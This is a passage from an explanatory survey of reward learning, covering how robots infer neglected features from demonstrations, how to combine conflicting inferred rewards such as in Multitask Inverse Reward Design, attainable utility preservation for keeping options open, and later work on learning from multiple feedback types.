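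Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The learned reward improved only when the robot named the neglected feature, and the gain was small, at 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards. The reward got slightly worse when the robot just asked for more demonstrations or showed what it had learned before asking. The researchers always supplied the correct feature, so this study tested the robot's explanations. Only the simulations tested whether the robot could find the neglected feature itself.

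New demonstrations don't help much if the person physically can't give better ones. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), had the robot show two motions and ask which was better, so a person could choose a motion they couldn't have demonstrated. The robot kept what it had learned about well-demonstrated features and started afresh on the neglected ones. In simulation, after five questions, this produced an average of 13 percent more reward than the standard method, and 30.8 percent more in the best case. In a study with twelve people, starting afresh and explaining what to look for each helped, and doing both helped more. But in simulations with only one neglected feature, performance later declined if the explanations kept directing attention to it, because the answers no longer showed how to balance it against the others.

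These methods find features that people neglect, which is only part of the choice set problem. If the joystick tilts the cup by the same amount every time, the robot could mistake that consistency for a deliberate choice. It could make the same mistake about a shopper who always overlooks the dull packet.

### Where unlisted options still matter

Although most preference training for language models uses explicit comparisons, implicit choice sets still matter when feedback is scarce. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared how much different kinds of feedback narrow down the possible rewards. Demonstrations narrowed them the most with five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration implies many unstated comparisons, but explicit comparisons did better when feedback was unlimited.

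The advantage of demonstrations depends on which options the person is assumed to have had. Larian and colleagues treat a demonstration as better than any alternative, but if the person couldn't have produced some of those alternatives, part of the extra information is false. The same problem could arise with language models if a system inferred rewards from answers that people write or edit. Someone who writes a simple proof may not know the elegant one, and a system that assumed they knew it would conclude that they prefer simple proofs.

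Explicit comparisons have a related weakness, because people may not notice the difference that matters. Xing calculates that if people give half as much attention to a difference between two answers, learning which answer is better takes about four times as many votes.

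## What should an agent believe when two inferred rewards conflict?

An agent that learns from several kinds of evidence can reach contradictory conclusions about the same person. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language confidently infers that she prefers toast, while one that learns from choices is equally confident that she prefers cake. At least one of them relies on a wrong assumption. Alice may say she wants toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake.

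The paper takes the two inferred rewards as given and looks for a probability distribution over the true reward with an appropriate amount of uncertainty, rather than trying to settle which of the two is right.

### Why multiplying the evidence fails

The standard Bayesian approach multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each piece of evidence. This works well when both models of the person are right. But suppose two methods estimate how much Alice values cake. One produces a bell curve centred on 0 and the other produces one centred on 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the curves and rescaling gives a curve centred on 5, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

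Under either original curve, the chance of a value as far from the centre as 5 is less than one in a million. Yet the combined curve is narrower than both, and 0 and 10 are each about seven standard deviations from its centre. Two methods that agreed on 5 would have produced exactly the same combined curve, so it doesn't show that these two disagreed.

The earlier *Simplifying Reward Design* (2018) also treated several rewards as evidence about a single true one. A designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method assumes that each reward leads to good behaviour in its own environment. That assumption may be false in Alice's case.

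### Acting without closing off options

Krasheninnikov and colleagues judge a distribution over rewards by how well an agent can use it. A household robot shouldn't have to learn how to paint the walls before it bakes a cake. It has to act before it knows everything, while preserving its *option value*, the ability to do things it may later learn people want.

For this they adapted attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method for limiting an agent's side effects. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest score:

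score = value of the action − λ × average loss of options

To calculate the loss for one candidate reward, the agent compares how much of that reward it could still collect after the action with how much it could collect after doing nothing. Gains count as zero. The agent then averages the losses over the distribution, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The original version of AUP includes the penalty in the reward, which discourages entire plans with a large impact. The adapted version applies the penalty only when choosing each action, so the agent can start such a plan and stop just before the step that would close off an option.

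### Four things to want from the distribution

The paper lists four properties that a good distribution should have, assuming that rewards are weighted sums of features.

If each feature's weight has its own small chance of being wrong, then wherever the two inferred rewards differ, one of the two values is probably right. The agent's distribution over rewards should therefore include every reward that takes each weight from one inferred reward or the other. If the two differ on ten features, there are 1,024 such combinations.

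The true reward may also lie between the two inputs. Suppose an assistant is booking a flight for Alice and can choose from flights that take 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6, or 1 hour for $9. She said she wants the shortest flight, so the assistant infers a reward where an hour of travel is as bad as spending $9. Her past bookings suggest that an hour is only as bad as spending 11 cents. The $9 flight is best under the first reward, and the $1 flight is best under the second. But the $2 flight is best if saving an hour is worth between $0.25 and $1.33 to her, and the $6 flight is best if it is worth between $1.33 and $3. The distribution over rewards should cover all of these possibilities so that the assistant knows to ask. Covering every mix of the two rewards' weights isn't enough, because an hour is as bad as spending $1 under both of the new mixes, so the $6 flight is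 never best.

One aim in combining two input rewards into a distribution over rewards is to preserve the behavior they agree on. If both lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap. In the strong version of this property, whenever both inputs lead to the same average amount of one feature, every reward in the distribution leads to that amount too. The medium version applies only when the inputs lead to the same amounts of all features, and the weak version only when every mix of the inputs does as well. Preserving agreement is a mistake if both inputs are wrong in the same way.

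**Balance.** The behaviours that the two inputs lead to should be about equally common in the distribution. Otherwise the agent may protect one option and neglect the other.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The paper's new method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behaviours that the two rewards produce instead of combining their weights. It builds on inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the true one. To produce one sample from the distribution, MIRD does the following:

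1. It draws a random share b between 0 and 1. The experiments used a distribution that favours shares near either end.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent pursuing the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from an agent pursuing the second.
3. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

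Repeating these steps with new shares builds the distribution. A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates agents pursuing every mix of the two rewards instead of just the original two.

The paper's first theorem concerns *feature expectations*, the average amount of each feature that results from pursuing a reward. For every reward in the MIRD distribution, they are a weighted average of those of the two inputs:

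F(sample) = b × F(first input) + (1 − b) × F(second input)

MIRD simulates trajectories whose average feature values are a weighted average of those the two input rewards lead to, then uses a type of inverse reinforcement learning that finds a reward whose feature expectations match the trajectories. If both inputs lead to the same amount of soap, any weighted average is also that amount, so MIRD satisfies the strong version of agreement. It also satisfies balance if neither input is more likely than the other to get a large weight.

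The second theorem guarantees that, measured by the true reward, pursuing any sampled reward is at least as good as pursuing the worse of the two inputs. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the true value of a sampled reward's behaviour is the same weighted average of the true values of the inputs' behaviours. If pursuing the first input is truly worth 2 and pursuing the second is worth 8, pursuing any sample is worth between 2 and 8.

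### What the guarantee leaves out

This protects the agent only as well as the worse of the two input rewards does. If both rewards would lead to disaster, every sample might too. The result is also exact only for average behaviour, since a small set of simulated trajectories can differ from the average by chance.

A more serious gap is that the theorem covers an agent that follows one sampled reward, while the paper assumes an agent that maximises expected reward over the whole distribution. When rewards are weighted sums, the second agent follows the average of the samples, which can lead to behaviour that no single sample would produce.

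For example, suppose a robot is ordering dinner for Alice, and one input reward depends only on taste while the other depends only on health. One meal scores 10 for taste and 0 for health, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 6 and 6 but contains nuts. The robot would order a meal without nuts if it maximised either input, but it would order the third meal if it maximised their average, because that meal averages 6 and the others average 5. If Alice is allergic to nuts, this is worse than following either input. The paper's appendix uses an abstract case of this kind to show that simpler methods can lose behaviour on which both inputs agree. The same thing could happen to an agent that averages MIRD's samples, because both inputs are possible samples: each explains its own trajectories as well as any other reward could.

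The guarantee also applies only in the environment where MIRD simulated the behaviour. In Alice's case, suppose half the simulated bookings are for the $1 flight and half for the $9 flight. MIRD then has to infer a single reward that ranks both flights above the two compromises. Dollars plus hours come to 10 for each of these flights but only 7 and 8 for the compromises, so the inferred reward has to *favour* high prices and long flights. If the simulated agents follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the inferred weights are about +2.3 per dollar and +2.3 per hour.

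Among the original four flights, this reward causes no more harm than the guarantee allows. But if a $20 flight lasting 20 hours became available, this reward would rank it first. Averaging the original rewards in different proportions would work much better here, because the averages can favour any of the four flights and always penalise spending money and time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that an agent moving to a new environment needs a distribution that contains the true reward, and that MIRD doesn't ensure this.

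### Seven methods compared

The paper compares MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler methods. In the table, a "blend" is a weighted average of rewards, and the agreement column gives the strongest version of agreement each method satisfies.

| Method | What the distribution contains | Every mix | Trade-offs | Agreement | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | One reward, the weighted sum of the inputs | No | No | Medium | No |
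| Gaussian | A bell curve around the midpoint | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| CC-in | Blends of the two inputs | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| CC-Θ | Blends of all the mixes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Every mix, with equal probability | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | Rewards that explain blended behaviour from the inputs | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Rewards that explain blended behaviour from all the mixes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

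Shah and his colleagues had used the additive method in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining different people's utility functions supports this method, but only when those functions are correct.

No method has all four properties, and none combines the strong version of agreement with coverage of every mix. The table's "yes" for balance is generous for both uniform points and MIRD-IF. If one input gives toast a weight of 1 and the other gives cake a weight of 0.5, two of the four mixes lead to toast and one leads to cake. The paper's appendix acknowledges this imbalance.

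### Flour, dough and cake

The researchers tested all seven methods in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or turn it into dough and then make cake or avocado toast. The agent can't undo any of these steps. The researchers ran each test with five random seeds and used the adapted version of AUP to choose actions.

In one setup, the first input gave cake a weight of 3 and the second gave toast a weight of 3, while both gave pasta a weight of 1. One of the mixes takes the zero for toast from the first input and the zero for cake from the second, which leaves pasta as the only food worth making. Agents using methods that cover every mix therefore kept the flour. Agents using MIRD and CC-in made dough, because no reward in their distributions led to pasta. The agent using the additive method went on to make cake or toast, because it had only one reward and so no reason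 to keep other options open.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues treat keeping the flour as correct when they test coverage of every mix, and making dough as correct when they test agreement, but both can't be correct in the same situation. If each weight might be wrong separately, Alice may want pasta, and the agent should keep the flour. If one of the two rewards is right as a whole, she doesn't want pasta, and refusing to make dough wastes time. The choice of method therefore depends on how the inference probably went wrong, which the experiment can't show.

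In another test, both input rewards gave cake a positive weight. The hand-written reward gave it a weight of 1. The other reward, inferred from a state of the world in which the kitchen already contained a cake, gave it about 0.1. The agent baked another cake under every method except the Gaussian one. That method's distribution for the value of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which implies a 22 percent chance that cake has negative value, so the agent didn't bake another.

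The Gaussian method's caution depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying both inputs by ten wouldn't change the preferences they represent, but it would raise the mean to 5.5 and leave the standard deviation at 0.71. The chance that cake is bad would then be practically zero. The formula overstates the uncertainty for the unscaled inputs, although it understated it for the estimates of 0 and 10.

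The final test checked how well each method balanced two inputs. One gave toast a weight of 1, and the other gave cake a weight that the researchers varied from 0.01 to 0.7. They also varied λ from 0.01 to 5. The desired behaviour was to make dough and then stop. The additive method always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favour the input with the larger weight, and MIRD was the more reliable of the two. Both work from the behaviour of a simulated agent, so a small weight on cake can count as much as a large one if it still leads the agent to bake.

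Sometimes, however, the agent did nothing under MIRD and MIRD-IF. If every simulated trajectory in a sample happens to make toast, inverse reinforcement learning may infer a negative weight on cake, and even on dough, because no cake was made. The agent then avoids making dough, although neither input reward penalized it.

These tests illustrate the properties well, but they all use one tiny kitchen, with inputs chosen to bring out each property. The agent also never asks Alice anything, so the tests leave out the learning that option value is supposed to make possible. The paper recommends MIRD for most uses and MIRD-IF when robustness matters more. If preserving options is the only goal, uniform points also works well and needs no simulation. MIRD takes a lot of computation to scale up, because every sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning.

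### When two sources are better than one

Combining sources can also help when they don't conflict. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) studied how much uncertainty about the reward remains even with unlimited data. For instance, demonstrations can't distinguish two rewards that lead to identical expert behaviour. If each of two sources can distinguish some rewards that the other can't, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than either source alone. But most of the sources they examined left similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they suggested gathering evidence from several environments. Larian and colleagues later used this idea to choose feedback across environments, where differences in how actions work reveal different constraints on the reward.

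These results assume that the model of each source is correct. The true reward then always fits both sources, and each new source can only narrow the possibilities. If a model is wrong, there may be no reward that fits both, as in Alice's case. Skalse and colleagues left misspecification to future work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) analyzes the worst case for inverse reinforcement learning, so a single pair of badly confused rewards is enough for a model to fail.

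In the more recent *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description across ten environments. They trained a separate reward model on each type, then combined the models by averaging them or by giving more weight to the more certain ones. The combination matched the best single type on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but was no better than the average type on a two-legged walker. All the feedback came from one true reward, though they also added random errors to it. Weighting by certainty wouldn't resolve Alice's case, because the two methods that disagree about her are both confident.

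In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) returned to multiplying likelihoods and made it practical for larger problems. They trained a neural network to predict the reward and its uncertainty from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together. Each type of feedback has its own likelihood, so nobody has to weight them by hand. On a grid with a cliff, the method scored 100 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is near-optimal, compared with 54.9 for averaging separately trained models.

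They also tested what happens when the assumed model of the feedback is wrong. In one case, the system assumed that comparisons were fairly reliable when they were almost random. On three grids, the combined method kept at least 90 percent of its normal performance when the comparisons, the ratings or the stops were corrupted. Corrupting the demonstrations cut performance to 38, 50 and 77 percent. The system had only one demonstration on each grid, along with 384 other pieces of feedback. Because it wrongly assumed a near-perfect demonstrator, that one demonstration could outweigh much of the sound evidence.

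This does test misspecification, but the corrupted feedback was mostly noisier than the system assumed. Unlike Alice's choices, none of it pointed consistently towards a different reward. Baur and colleagues leave systematic biases in real human feedback to future work, and neither they nor Metz and colleagues compare their methods with MIRD.
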